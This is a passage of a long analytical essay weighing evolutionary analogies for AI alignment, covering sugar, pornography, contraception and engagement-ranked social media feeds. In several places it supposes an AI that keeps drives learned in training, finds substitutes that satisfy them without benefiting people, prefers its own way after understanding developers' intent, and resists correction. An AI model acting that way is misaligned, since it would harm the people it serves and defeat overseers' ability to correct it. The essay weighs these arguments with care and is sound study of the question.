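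Another critic pointed out that this makes the example count against the AI argument, which holds that an agent's choices become stranger as its power grows. If people eat ice cream chiefly because bears are hard to farm, then greater power would bring their choices closer to the aliens' forecast. The same critic thought the general argument still held, because people who could engineer any food, or alter their own taste buds, would probably choose something odder than either dish. That may be so, but the history of dessert can't confirm a prediction about the future.

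Someone who knew that human ancestors were often short of energy, and that eating sugar and fat was rewarding, could have predicted that people with cheap food would eat too much of both, which would have been enough to warn of obesity and diabetes. Yudkowsky is right that no one could have predicted ice cream specifically, but the harm came from the general tendency, which many other recipes would have satisfied equally well.

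For AI this is only partly reassuring. Developers who could identify the general direction of a system's drives would have some warning of what it was likely to overdo, even if they could not picture the result. They would need more than the training history for that, though. The history of selection suggests sugar and fat. It took experiments on living animals to find the gut sensors and the effect of temperature, and a ward full of volunteers to show how much faster people eat when the food is soft and dense. Developers can run experiments of that kind on an AI, provided they do so before the system has the equivalent of a food industry. (Quintin Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) goes further and denies that the ice cream case teaches anything new about alignment.)

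The aliens would have had the most trouble predicting diet cola and semaglutide. They could not have inferred from a hungry primate's taste for honey that its descendants would buy sweet drinks without calories, or inject themselves with a drug to reduce their appetite. To predict that, they would have needed to know what else people cared about, such as their health and looks, and how often those concerns would outweigh their appetite.

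## Pornography and the sexual drive

Sexual arousal can begin and run its course without a partner. *Auditory Cues Alter the Magnitude and Valence of Subjective Sexual Arousal* notes that pictures, films, sound recordings, stories and fantasy can all trigger it. Natural selection favored reproduction, which takes a partner, and the resulting drive responds to how a partner looks, sounds and moves. Almost anything with those features was a person until people could make realistic pictures, which can now supply them too. Orgasm brings temporary satiety with or without a partner, whereas a mouse's gut can distinguish sugar from sweetener within a couple of days.

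Researchers have studied body shape more than any other cue. Women's breasts enlarge at puberty, whereas other primates usually develop them only in a first pregnancy. *Buttocks or Breasts?* reviews the theory that ancestral men came to see breasts as a sign of youth and good nutrition. Genital response can also occur without much sign of desire. In *A sex difference in features that elicit genital response* (2005), 18 heterosexual women and 18 heterosexual men watched six films of people and one of nonhuman primates, and the women showed small genital responses even to the film of nonhuman primates. One theory is that women's genital response is a reflex that protects against injury, so it would be poor evidence of what they want.

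### Testing the supernormal label

*Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction* takes the term "supernormal stimulus" from Tinbergen by way of the psychologist Deirdre Barrett, whose book on the subject covered examples from candy to pornography. *Is Internet Pornography Causing Sexual Dysfunctions?* makes the fullest case for applying the term to internet pornography. Video arouses people more than other pornography or fantasy does, new material arouses them more than familiar material, and streaming sites let viewers choose from an unlimited free supply and switch to something new whenever their interest drops.

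Experiments on exaggerated bodies support a mild version of this. In *Attractiveness of the female body* (2017), Marković and Bulut showed 456 people sets of six computer-generated figures that ranged from less to more feminine in waist-to-hip ratio, breasts or buttocks. The figures that both men and women chose as most attractive were more feminine than those they chose as most average. In *Tendencies Toward Supernormality/Subnormality in Generating Attractive and Unattractive Female and Male Avatars* (2023), by the same researchers, 101 people resized six body parts to make the most and least attractive bodies they could. The attractive bodies tended to be moderately exaggerated, while extreme proportions appeared mostly in the unattractive ones. So the response peaks a little beyond the average, much like a gull chick's response to the width of a rod.

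Brain imaging fits this too. In *Optimal Waist-to-Hip Ratios in Women Activate Neural Reward Centers in Men*, Platek and Singh (2010) showed men photographs of naked women before and after surgery that moved body fat to give a waist-to-hip ratio of about 0.7. The photographs taken after surgery produced more activity in a reward area of the brain. But women of reproductive age average between 0.70 and 0.80, so the surgery only brought these bodies to the edge of the ordinary range. *Perceived Waist-to-Hip Ratio Predicts Attractiveness, Age, and Parity Judgments* adds that nearly all such research uses nude or barely dressed figures, which may make the ratio look more important than it is in daily life.

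Zakreski, Marečková and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of natural and artificial bodies in *Subjective Responses of Gynephilic Men and Women*. They asked 649 Czech adults attracted to women, 604 of them men, to rate six kinds of nude images. Participants rated AI-generated women the most sexually attractive, ahead of photographs of real women. They rated photographs of women with surgically exaggerated lips, breasts and hips lowest, roughly level with hentai (pornographic Japanese cartoon art). The kind of image accounted for about 23 percent of the variation in attractiveness ratings once other factors were set aside, a large effect. On a five-point scale of pleasantness, the AI images averaged about 4.0, the photographs of real women 3.5 and those of surgically exaggerated women 2.2.

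Participants preferred the AI images to the photographs, even though they could see that the AI images were less realistic. The comparison somewhat favored the AI images, because the researchers generated several figures for each body type and kept the best, and three of their five main prompts asked for an attractive face. The low score of the exaggerated bodies is harder to attribute to such differences, since those women wore high heels and their poses were, if anything, more seductive. Idealizing the figures would therefore please these viewers more than exaggerating them.

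All these experiments compare one image with another, so they don't test whether any image arouses people more than a willing partner does. An image would have to do so to be "supernormal" in the strict sense.

### Novelty and boredom

The argument from novelty starts with the Coolidge effect in farm animals. A ram that has mated with one ewe until he stops trying will start again when a new ewe replaces her, and he mates more often with the new ewe than he would if the first one came back. *The Habituation of Sexual Responses in Men and Women* (Dawson, 2012) reports strong evidence for the effect in sheep and cattle and mixed evidence in rodents. Male prairie voles, which form lasting pairs, were slightly more likely to mount the familiar female.

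People tire of repeated erotic material. In *Changes in the magnitude of the eyeblink startle response* (2000), men who repeatedly saw the same film segment became less aroused and less absorbed. A new segment reversed both declines, and the old segment then had a stronger effect again. Dawson ran two studies, with 38 men and 38 women in all, that followed nine presentations of familiar material with two of new material. Women's genital response faded about as much as men's, although it should resist fading if it is a protective reflex.

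The effect is weaker under conditions closer to real use. About twenty young American men provided semen samples in six sessions over two weeks while watching different scenes with the same two performers. They showed no reliable decline. When a new actress appeared in the seventh session, they ejaculated sooner and produced more semen. Each change averaged about 0.4 standard deviations of the men's individual changes and barely reached significance on a one-tailed test.

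Boredom is corrective feedback, but it reduces interest in a particular film and leaves the appetite for pornography in general intact. When the supply is unlimited, boredom becomes a reason to click on the next video. *Novelty, conditioning and attentional bias to sexual rewards* found that activity in one brain region fell faster over repeated sexual images in people with compulsive sexual behaviour than in healthy volunteers. Images of money produced no such difference. The result suggests that the heaviest users may get bored fastest, though the sample was small and the key comparison was barely significant (p = 0.049).

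Gary Wilson, in a TEDx talk that millions have watched, went further and claimed that endless novelty dulls men's response to their real partners. Sculley and Watkins (2022), in *The Great Porn Experiment V2.0*, tested a version of this claim with preregistered predictions. In a laboratory experiment, 123 heterosexual men rated photographs of five women, watched a one-minute slideshow of actresses who were clothed, nude or having sex, and then rated the same five women along with five new ones. Contrary to one prediction, the pornographic slideshows did not reduce the men's ratings of the familiar women any more than the clothed one did. As another prediction stated, the men rated familiar women less favourably relative to new ones after pornography. But the "familiar" women were strangers whose photographs the men had seen a minute or so before, so the experiment did not test how men respond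 to their real partners.

### Whether the substitute displaces partners

Pornography is common enough that large-scale displacement should be visible. According to national surveys cited in *The Pornography "Rebooting" Experience*, 76 percent of Australian men and 41 percent of women had used it in the past year, and 47 percent of American men and 16 percent of women used it at least monthly.

*Porn use and men's and women's sexual performance* (Sommet and Berent, 2023) is the largest longitudinal study. It analysed questionnaire answers from 105,453 people, mostly in their early twenties, whom a French comedy YouTuber had recruited from his audience, and followed 21,898 of them over at least two of three yearly waves. Its main method compares each person with themselves in another year, so stable traits such as temperament or upbringing cannot produce the result. The table shows the change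 in each outcome, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in pornography use.

| Outcome | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling sexually capable | −0.08 | +0.08 |
| Sexual functioning | −0.10 | +0.07 |
| Partner's sexual satisfaction | −0.23 | −0.04 (not distinguishable from zero) |

Most of these effects are small, and they run in opposite directions for men and women. The largest, on the satisfaction of men's partners, was measured in only 1,002 people in couples, and it did not clearly reappear when Sommet and Berent split satisfaction into two narrower measures. They think men may be comparing themselves with the performers and losing confidence. That would be a harm, but a different one from losing interest in partners. In the study's data, people who used more pornography tended to have a higher sex drive, and this association was stronger in women.

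Comparing people with themselves doesn't settle which change came first. A man who starts to doubt his performance may turn to pornography, and a bad year could cause both the doubt and the pornography use. *The Potential Associations of Pornography Use with Sexual Dysfunctions* describes a panel of 1,052 Dutch adolescents in which pornography use predicted lower sexual satisfaction later, and low satisfaction predicted more pornography use. *Effects of Pornography Use and Demographic Parameters on Sexual Response* cites a meta-analysis of 50 studies in which men's satisfaction with their sexual relationships suffered only above a certain level of use, and women's did not. In couples, satisfaction also depends on what the other partner watches, as *But What's Your Partner Up to?* argues from data that include 200 American couples.

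The best evidence on whole populations is against the idea that pornography displaces sex with partners. Jean Twenge and colleagues found that American adults in the early 2010s had sex about nine fewer times a year than in the late 1990s. Sculley and Watkins report that pornography did not account for the fall, which was steeper among people who abstained from it. Abstainers differ from users in religion and much else, so this doesn't show that pornography keeps anyone from having less sex. But if it were replacing partners on a large scale, the fall should have been steeper among users. Sculley and Watkins also cite a representative panel of American couples in which pornography use predicted a worse marriage later on for men and a better one for women.

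### Distress and disapproval

Some users clearly come to harm. The World Health Organization's current classification of diseases includes compulsive sexual behaviour disorder, and *Quantifying Opponent Process Dynamics in Pornography Use and Masturbation* cites a survey of 42 countries that estimated problematic pornography use at 3.2 to 16.6 percent of the population. Researchers still disagree about whether to call such use an addiction. *Online Porn Addiction* notes that the brain evidence for addiction comes largely from small samples of heterosexual men, studied at a single point in time.

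Distress reported in surveys can also reflect moral disapproval. People who think pornography is wrong are more likely to call themselves addicted to it, even when they use little. Psychologists call this moral incongruence, and *From Pornography to Somatic Symptoms* describes it and loss of control as separate routes to distress. Under *The World Federation of Societies of Biological Psychiatry guidelines*, clinicians should not diagnose the disorder when someone's distress comes only from moral or religious disapproval.

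This makes regret a less reliable sign for the analogy with AI than it was with ice cream. A devout man who watches pornography once a month and hates himself for it has failed by the standard of reflective endorsement, and his unhappiness is real. But an observer can infer more from it about his principles than about whether pornography gave him less than sex with a partner would have. A 20-year-old man quoted in *Clarifying and extending our understanding of problematic pornography use* came much closer to describing hollowness when he said he felt unsatisfied "because I wasn't with someone."

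### AI-generated images and companions

When surveyed in late 2023, 60 percent of Zakreski's participants who had ever watched pornography had never come across any made by AI, and under 4 percent saw it often. Both figures have probably changed a good deal since then. An AI generator can produce a new image on request, adjusted to one viewer's tastes, so it removes the remaining limits on novelty and choice.

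Companion chatbots change the substitute in a more important way, because they reply. In *Erotic AI Chatbots Offer Research Opportunities for the Behavioral Sciences*, Pearson and Curtis (2025) urged researchers to study the sexually explicit ones, which lack the restraint of mainstream assistants. A 2025 survey by the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University found that 19 percent of American adults had chatted at least once with an AI playing a romantic partner, though having tried one is weak evidence that it replaced a human partner.

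People can evidently become attached to someone who doesn't exist. *Fictosexuality, Fictoromance, and Fictophilia* studied online discussions among people who love fictional characters. Many described the characters as more attractive than real people, but they most often mentioned emotional safety, since a character cannot reject or disappoint them. A companion chatbot offers the same safety and also replies to the user.

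Evidence that chatbots replace human contact is weak so far. In a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI researchers in 2025, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, and those who spent more time on it ended up lonelier and socialized less. But participants chose how long to spend on it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more. Similarly, *Perceived loneliness, problematic pornography use, and psychological distress in Ecuadorian university students* linked these three problems in 2026 but could not establish which came first.

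### A bundle of drives

Most people who use pornography apparently still want a partner, although the evidence is mostly indirect. Nearly 98 percent of Zakreski's participants had watched it, and almost 93 percent had had at least one female partner. Sculley and Watkins cite studies in which users report more sexual activity and more partners than non-users. The simplest explanation is that a partner satisfies several drives at once, including attachment, status and the wish for children, while pornography supplies cues only for arousal. The male beetle, by contrast, seems to have had no other drive that could draw him away from the bottle.

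On an optimistic reading, this overlap keeps people looking for partners, because a substitute that satisfies one drive better than a partner does still leaves the others unmet. On a pessimistic reading, this lasts only until someone builds a good substitute for each of the other things a partner provides.

A bundle of rewards is much harder to replace with any single substitute than with an easily obtained combination of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a man values a partner at 6 for arousal, 7 for companionship, 4 for standing among his friends and 5 for the prospect of children, for a total of 22. Pornography scores 8 for arousal and nothing else, so it falls well short. Adding a chatbot that scores 8 for companionship brings the substitutes to 16. That is still less than 22, but the effort and risk of rejection involved in finding and keeping a partner also count. If they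 subtract 7, the substitutes win by 16 to 15, although nothing has replaced status or children.

The sum assumes that companionship consists only of cues such as attention and kind replies. Many people also want somebody on the other end to care about them, and better replies would not satisfy that wish if they knew that nobody was there. It is unknown how many people would still insist on a real person if they had an artificial companion good enough to tempt them.

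The optimistic reading carries over to an AI only if training gives it several drives that all lead to the same thing people value. For example, a drive toward pleasing conversation and another toward accurate answers might keep it dealing with real people as long as only real people satisfied both. Pornography shows that such a combination of drives can survive a strong substitute for what satisfies one of them. But people have had to wait for others to invent substitutes for the rest, while a sufficiently capable AI could look for all the substitutes at once.

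## Contraception and the gap between sex and reproduction

Contraception lets people have sex without pregnancy, the one result of sex that natural selection rewarded. The partner is real, unlike in pornography, which supplies only some of a partner's cues. This matters to the argument about AI because reproduction is the closest thing evolution has to a single target, and hundreds of millions of people now deliberately avoid it. Critics reply that evolution has no target, or that humans have reproduced more successfully than any other large animal.

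### What selection rewarded and what people want

Biologists call reproductive success *fitness*, which in its simplest version is the number of offspring an individual contributes to the next generation. In an example from Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, 1 percent of moths survive to breed and each survivor leaves 300 offspring, so the average fitness is 3. If a gene for darker wings raises survival to 1.33 percent, its carriers have an average fitness of 4. If the carriers start as half the population, they make up almost 90 percent of it seven generations later.

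Inclusive genetic fitness also counts how much an individual helps relatives who share its genes to reproduce. A child shares half of a parent's genes, and a niece shares a quarter of an aunt's. A woman who helps her sister raise two extra children therefore adds as much to her inclusive fitness as if she had raised one more of her own.

Someone who wanted inclusive fitness most would behave very unlike most people. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, another page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that sperm and egg banks let people have hundreds of offspring, but hardly anyone cared. The banks have to pay their donors, while people line up to buy a new video game. A commenter on Sotala's post estimated that donating sperm privately over the internet, with someone else raising the child, costs the donor about $125 each time and has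 roughly a 10 percent chance of pregnancy per cycle. At one donation per cycle, that is around $1,250 per pregnancy.

Yudkowsky and Soares also report an online poll in which a "shady superbeing" offers, for one dollar, to have a million children born next year who each carry one of the respondent's chromosomes, with the consent of parents the respondent will never meet. Of more than 1,500 people who answered, 51 percent accepted at that price and 30 percent accepted at $10,000. Yudkowsky and Soares divide a million by a person's 46 chromosomes and equate the offer with having 21,739 children. A parent passes on only 23 chromosomes to each child, so about 43,000 would be closer, and about half the respondents wouldn't pay a dollar for that. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll very seriously, because Yudkowsky's Twitter followers are an odd sample and some people may simply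 have distrusted the superbeing.

People who desired sex, loved their partners and looked after their infants left descendants whether or not they wanted fitness, so natural selection did not require a desire for fitness itself. Nobody could have had that desire before people understood natural selection, which, as Yudkowsky noted in an early post, *Thou Art Godshatter*, happened less than two centuries ago.

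### How many children people have, and how many they want

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she went through her childbearing years at the current year's birth rates. Ritchie (2026) reports in *Which countries have fertility rates above the replacement level* that the worldwide rate has fallen from almost 5 in 1950 to 2.2. A rich country needs a rate of about 2.1 to keep its population steady without migration.

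*Startling Math of TFR* (2026), a note from the Japanese bank MUFG, lists United Nations fertility estimates for the twenty largest economies. Only Saudi Arabia, at 2.27 births per woman, is above the replacement rate of 2.1. India is at 1.93, the United States at 1.62, Japan at 1.23, China at 1.03 and South Korea at 0.76. Africa is the only region still well above replacement, with a rate of 4.0 according to the Pew Research Center.

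Contraception lets people limit births but doesn't explain why they want to. Researchers have also credited rising incomes, women's paid work and the fall in child mortality with lowering birth rates, and they still argue over how much each contributed. French birth rates began to fall in the eighteenth century, long before the pill.

Surveys suggest that people want more children than they have. In 2023 Gallup found that Americans considered 2.7 children ideal on average, about one more than the current American fertility rate. That question was about families in general, so it probably overstates how many children respondents wanted for themselves. In a 2025 survey of 14,000 people in 14 countries for the United Nations Population Fund, about one in five said they had not had, or did not expect to have, the number they wanted. Money was the most common obstacle. Around a third of adults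 in the survey had experienced an unintended pregnancy. Other people want no children. A 2022 study that Sotala cites found that 22 percent neither had nor wanted any.

Some people end up with fewer children than they would endorse on reflection, but few would blame the availability of contraception. They mostly blame the cost of housing and childcare, or the lack of a suitable partner.

### Why this case differs from the others

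A condom doesn't exaggerate any cue, and nobody finds sex more attractive because of it. Nothing here is a supernormal stimulus.

A woman taking the pill also knows that it prevents pregnancy and takes it for that reason, unlike the jewel beetle, which courts a bottle as it would a female. She may want to finish a degree, recover from the last birth, give more time to the children she already has, or have none. Most users approve of the choice after thinking about it, and sex with contraception is not hollow by their standard, because they mostly wanted affection and pleasure from it. Of the three standards of loss set out earlier, it clearly fails only the selecting process's own.

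The case is useful to Yudkowsky and Soares because people who use contraception are content with the result. In the analogy, AI developers correspond to natural selection and the AI to the couple. Developers might train a system to treat people well, and it might acquire drives that lead it to do so in training. Later it could find a way to satisfy those drives without benefiting anyone. It may fully understand what the developers intended and, after thinking it over, prefer its own way.

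Sugar and pornography leave some hope that an agent will come to regret its substitutes and correct itself. Contraception offers less hope, because people can use it knowing that it prevents reproduction, without feeling guilty or wanting to be corrected. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (2022) imagines future AIs using "goodness-condoms" to get everything they want from the universe without any risk of producing real fun.

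It is less clear from contraception how large the loss would be. Most people still have children and go to great trouble over them, so an AI that cared about human welfare as much as the average adult cares about having a family might still provide a good deal of it. Whether that would last depends on what the AI could invent later, and the dispute about humans also comes down to future inventions.

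### Whether evolution had a target

Sotala thinks the usual argument misdescribes selection. When English factories blackened the trees, dark peppered moths hid better from birds and became common. Selection favoured pale moths again after the air cleared. Some bacteria go through a similar cycle. A strain that makes a toxin and its antidote kills its rivals. Once every survivor is immune, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection removes it and then the antidote. A strain that makes both then has an advantage again.

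In Sotala's account, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time. In his example, a breeder likes pale moths, and the gene version for pale wings leaves 45 copies in the next generation for each current copy, while the version for dark wings leaves 32.5. It would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness, because the breeder was selecting for paleness and the two numbers measure how strongly.

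Philosophers of biology disagree in a similar way. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* describes two kinds of definition that have coexisted for decades, one based on differences in fitness and the other on traits that cause reproductive success. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) examines four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that each can be read as measuring the intensity of selection. Sotala's reading is therefore respectable, but it doesn't rule out the ordinary one. As a commenter on his post observed, animals selected for long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat have been selected all along for the rule "long if cold, short otherwise", and both halves of the rule raise inclusive fitness.

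Sotala's claim that humans were never selected to want sex alone, with babies as a side effect, matters more for contraception. Infants die without care, so somebody also had to want to keep children alive. Some foraging societies limited family size by infanticide or neglect, while farmers, for whom children were useful labour, had larger families. Sotala concludes that selection left people with many desires, including one for children, and a flexible way of weighing them against each other. Modern couples still have those desires but weigh them under new conditions.

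He then draws the opposite lesson for AI. He argues that if selection for a mixture of changing traits still produced creatures that care for their young, training aimed at one constant goal ought to produce something more reliable.

Commenters raised two good objections. First, foragers may have practised infanticide, but their societies did not have fertility below replacement, as rich societies now do, so modern contraception has changed the outcome as well as the method. Second, some human drives are abstract enough to produce entirely new behaviour when circumstances change. People eradicated smallpox out of the same fear of death and concern for others that their ancestors had, although nobody could try to eradicate a disease until quite recently. Sotala answered that ancient people would have understood and applauded this. That is fair, but it supports his case only if humans would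 also applaud what an AI's old drives lead it to do with new powers.

In the same exchange he accepted a weaker version of the evolutionary argument, that an AI's behaviour may shift by some unknown amount outside training. He rejects the claim that human history shows that a catastrophic shift is the default. The disagreement is over the size of the shift, and observing one species for the few generations since reliable contraception arrived provides very little evidence about that.

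### Eight billion people

Jacob Cannell accepts that evolution had something like a target and says that humans hit it. His *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* measures evolution's success by how many copies it makes of the genes that define a species. On a scale where a typical great ape scores 1, he puts humans above 10,000. The human population passed eight billion in November 2022, up from 2.5 billion only 70 years earlier (Wills 2022, *Eight billion people*). Humans and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of total mammal weight, according to *The Selfish Machine*.

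Cannell says it is irrelevant that individual humans don't think about fitness, since the score is all that counts. A commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* adds that human genes made all those copies without any need for people to want them to. Had growing intelligence tended to defeat reproduction, Cannell argues, there should be ruins left by clever species that lost interest in breeding. None have turned up. (He allows that observers would not exist in any world where their own ancestors had done this, so human survival alone proves little.)

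Cannell's critics dispute using total numbers as the score, because selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even when this lowers the total. One commenter imagined a gene A that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others but lowers everyone's reproduction a little for each copy in the population, and a gene B that does the reverse. Gene A spreads until every member has it, even if the species then dies out, and gene B disappears, although it would have made the species more numerous. Cannell replied that selection also acts between groups and between species, but most biologists think selection at those levels is much weaker.

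The modern reproductive record looks worse when measured by relative frequency, because the people with the most control over their fertility tend to use it to have fewer children than average. They forgo many possible offspring, since a sperm donor can have a hundred.

But the condom example obscures Cannell's valid point that a proxy drive can also serve its target well under new technology. The twentieth century's population growth came largely from better food, sanitation and vaccines, which people wanted mainly because they wanted their children to live. That drive served reproduction very well for generations. Contraception then brought fertility down, often in the same countries and within the same lifetimes. Human history therefore contains one large success and one partial failure of the same set of drives under new technology, and it would be a mistake to cite only one.

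### Wanting children without wanting fitness

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this criticism in *A lot of people want kids*. They accept that many people care deeply about having children but deny that this is the same as caring about genes. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, leaves the child's personality unchanged, and gives the child immunity to every disease and a much longer life. They expect that many parents would be delighted, and that nearly everyone would accept the treatment once it was cheap and proven. In evolutionary terms these parents would have failed completely, because their children would carry no copies of their genes.

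Yudkowsky and Soares think the gap between sex and reproduction will widen, because whenever technology has offered people more of what they like at the expense of reproduction, people have taken it. If AIs come to care about friendliness only the way humans care about genetic fitness, Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AIs to invent something that is to friendliness what birth control is to reproduction.

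The DNA test is plausible, and it separates two desires that almost always go together. Adoptive parents love children who carry none of their genes. But many couples pay for repeated rounds of fertility treatment with their own eggs and sperm when donated ones would be more likely to work, so genetic connection matters to many people, whatever they think it consists of. Nobody knows how those couples would react to a treatment that removed it.

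One of Sotala's commenters objected more sharply that anyone who appeals to imaginary technology is no longer arguing from history. The historical record includes contraception and sperm banks, but also eight billion people, while DNA-free children are a forecast. Arguments from the human case therefore support only claims about what has already happened, and the prediction that the gap between sex and reproduction will keep widening needs separate support.

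Soares concedes that evolution can't want anything, so there is no fact about whether it "wanted" descendants or copies of a genome. He doesn't find this reassuring, because an AI might likewise decide that human wishes are too incoherent to count as a goal, and might not care much about them anyway. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because people, unlike selection, can notice a divergence, complain about it, and change the training.

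### Correction by further selection

Selection continues, however. If people differ in how many children they have, and some of the difference is genetic, the next generation will contain more of the genes associated with large families. Over generations, this may offset contraception's effect on birth rates.

Ten women whose family sizes average 2, with a variance of 2, are enough to show how this works:

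| Children per woman | Women | Children in such families |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 20 |

The average woman has 2 children, but the average child comes from a bigger family, because big families contain more of the children and childless women contribute none. Averaged over the 20 children, family size is (2×1 + 4×2 + 6×3 + 8×4) / 20 = 3. The difference between the two averages, 3 − 2 = 1, is the *selection differential*.

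Children resemble their parents only partly. *Heritability* is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. Animal breeders multiply the two numbers to predict the change per generation:

change = heritability × selection differential = 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

The next generation would average 2.2 children, the one after that 2.4, and so on, as long as the environment stayed constant and the spread of family sizes kept the differential at 1.

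At that rate, a country with the American fertility rate of 1.62 would return to 2.1 in two and a half generations, or around 75 years. South Korea, starting from 0.76, would need about seven generations. By then, without immigration, a new generation there would be about a thirtieth the size of the present one.

The heritability in the example is realistic. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) surveys twin and family studies, most of which estimate it at 0.2 to 0.4 in modern populations. Among Danish women, it was close to zero before birth rates began to fall and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during the decline. When nearly everyone marries and has as many children as they can, inherited differences in the wish for children have little effect on family size. Kim and Lee (2019) suggest that looser expectations about family life have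 since allowed these differences to affect it more. Contraception may therefore have newly exposed the wish for children to natural selection.

### What the projections assume

Collins and Page added this effect to the United Nations' method of projecting population. The UN model assumes that after a country's fertility has fallen, it settles around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with the breeders' formula, using a heritability of 0.3 and a generation of six five-year steps, which raises fertility by about 0.05 children every five years.

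| Projection | World fertility around 2100 | World population |
|---|---|---|
| UN method, as Collins and Page ran it | 1.82 | 11.3 billion in 2100 |
| The same with heritability | 2.21 | 12.4 billion in 2100 |
| UN, 2024 edition | 1.8 | peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026 | not given here | peak of 9 billion around 2056 |

The last row comes from a paper by two economists, which bne IntelliNews describes in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. They estimate that the world needs about 2.2 births per woman to replace its population, given child mortality in poorer countries, and that fertility probably fell below that level in 2026. The UN expects this to happen two decades later.

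Fertility has so far not made an early rebound. In a 2013 working paper, whose abstract First Things reprinted in *Fertility Is Going to Go Up*, Collins and Oliver Richards proposed that a recent rise in developed countries was the start of a broad return to fertility above replacement, but it was not. American fertility was about 1.8 in 2015 and has since dropped by almost 0.2, whereas the later model's average rise would have added 0.1. Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025) reports that countries whose rate falls to 1.5 or less have stayed low. But most have been there for only a generation or two, which is too short to show whether selection is pushing fertility back up.

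*Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022) explains how a population can shrink even when high fertility tends to pass from mother to daughter. In its example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters on average and low-fertility women have 0.33. A high-type woman's daughter has an 80 percent chance of being high-type, and a low-type woman's daughter has a 25 percent chance. A hundred high-type women therefore have 120 daughters, of whom 96 are high-type. Once the ratio between the types is stable, there are also about 32 low-type women for every hundred high-type women, and they have roughly 3 high-type daughters. The next generation then has about 99 high-type women, and because the ratio is stable, both groups shrink by about 1 percent a generation.

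Arenberg and colleagues acknowledge that fixed chances like these describe cultural inheritance better than genetic inheritance, because a gene for large families would become harder to lose as it spread. Their other objection, that high-fertility groups are themselves having fewer children, applies to both. Fertility fell in 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries they examined, and in all 16 of the groups into which they divided India by region, religion, education and rural or urban residence. If even the most fertile group ends up below replacement, its growing share can't keep the population from declining.

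The dispute is about whether the environment will stay stable. Robin Hanson's *How Long Will Population Fall?* notes that the heritability model assumes the worldwide decline would soon level off for other reasons. Collins and Page admit that new ways of living could keep fertility low, and mention virtual reality attractive enough to change how people interact. Selection pushes fertility upward generation by generation, but each new contraceptive, career or entertainment can lower it again within a few years.

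### Whose purposes the correction serves

Satiety and dieting can help a person who overeats, but further natural selection doesn't help a couple who chose to have one child. Over several generations, it replaces them with the descendants of people who chose to have more children or didn't choose how many to have.

Selection could favour traits other than a stronger wish for children. Collins and Page also list conscientiousness, the ability to attract a mate and physiology, and take no position on which matters most. A gene that made people careless with contraception would spread just as well as one that made them love babies, and so might one that weakened their interest in study or work that competes with raising a family. People who value such study or work would have reason to see the correction as a loss, even though it moved behaviour back toward reproduction.

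People might also be able to prevent natural selection from making this correction. A commenter on Cannell's post argued that selection this slow is easy to oppose, because people can change their culture, their technology or eventually their genes much faster than selection can change them. In the AI case, humans would be trying to apply the correction, and they would want it to work before the system could resist it in the same way.

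## Engagement-optimized media

Unlike most people who use contraception, many people who use social media are not content with the result. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 survey of 1,933 American adults, more than half of whom said they used their smartphones too much. About 40 percent wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth, while 42 percent wanted no change.

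The drives involved are less specific than a taste for sugar. The psychologist William Brady and colleagues argue that people have a bias toward information that is prestigious, moral, emotional or about their own group. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) set out to test this theory in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Attention to such information presumably helped people in small communities learn whom to copy and whom to avoid. Social media software now selects for whatever holds that attention, and clickbait similarly exploits curiosity by promising knowledge that it doesn't deliver.

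### How a feed is ranked

A recommender system is the software that decides which posts or videos each user sees, and in what order. Early social media feeds simply showed the newest posts first. Most large platforms now rank mainly by predicted *engagement*, which means clicks, likes, replies, viewing time and anything else users do that the platform can record. The process is a loop:

1. The system collects candidate posts. X, formerly Twitter, draws them both from accounts the user follows and from everyone else's posts.
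2. A neural network trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to take each of several actions on each post.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to give the post a score.
4. It filters and sorts the posts, and the user sees the ones with the highest scores.
5. It records what the user does, and engineers use those records to train the next version of the network.

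In symbols, the formula that X has published is

score = Σ (weight × probability of action)

*X's algorithm source code drops*, from PPC Land, lists 15 user actions that X's algorithm predicts. Most are signs of interest, such as liking, replying to or lingering on a post, but they also include blocking, muting and reporting, which count against the post. In 2021, TikTok's system reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

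An invented example with two posts and four actions shows how much depends on the weights:

| Action | Weight | Probability for a friend's photographs | Probability for an angry political post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Reply | 15 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Linger for two minutes | 10 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Ask to see less like it | −50 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| **Score** | | **0.50** | **0.95** |

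The angry post ranks first, although the user is only a quarter as likely to like it and six times as likely to ask for less of the same. If the company tripled the penalty in the last row to −150, the photographs would score 0.40 and the angry post 0.35, so the photographs would rank first. The order would change even though the user's reactions stayed the same, because it also depends on how much the company counts each reaction. None of the rows records whether the user was glad to have seen the post.

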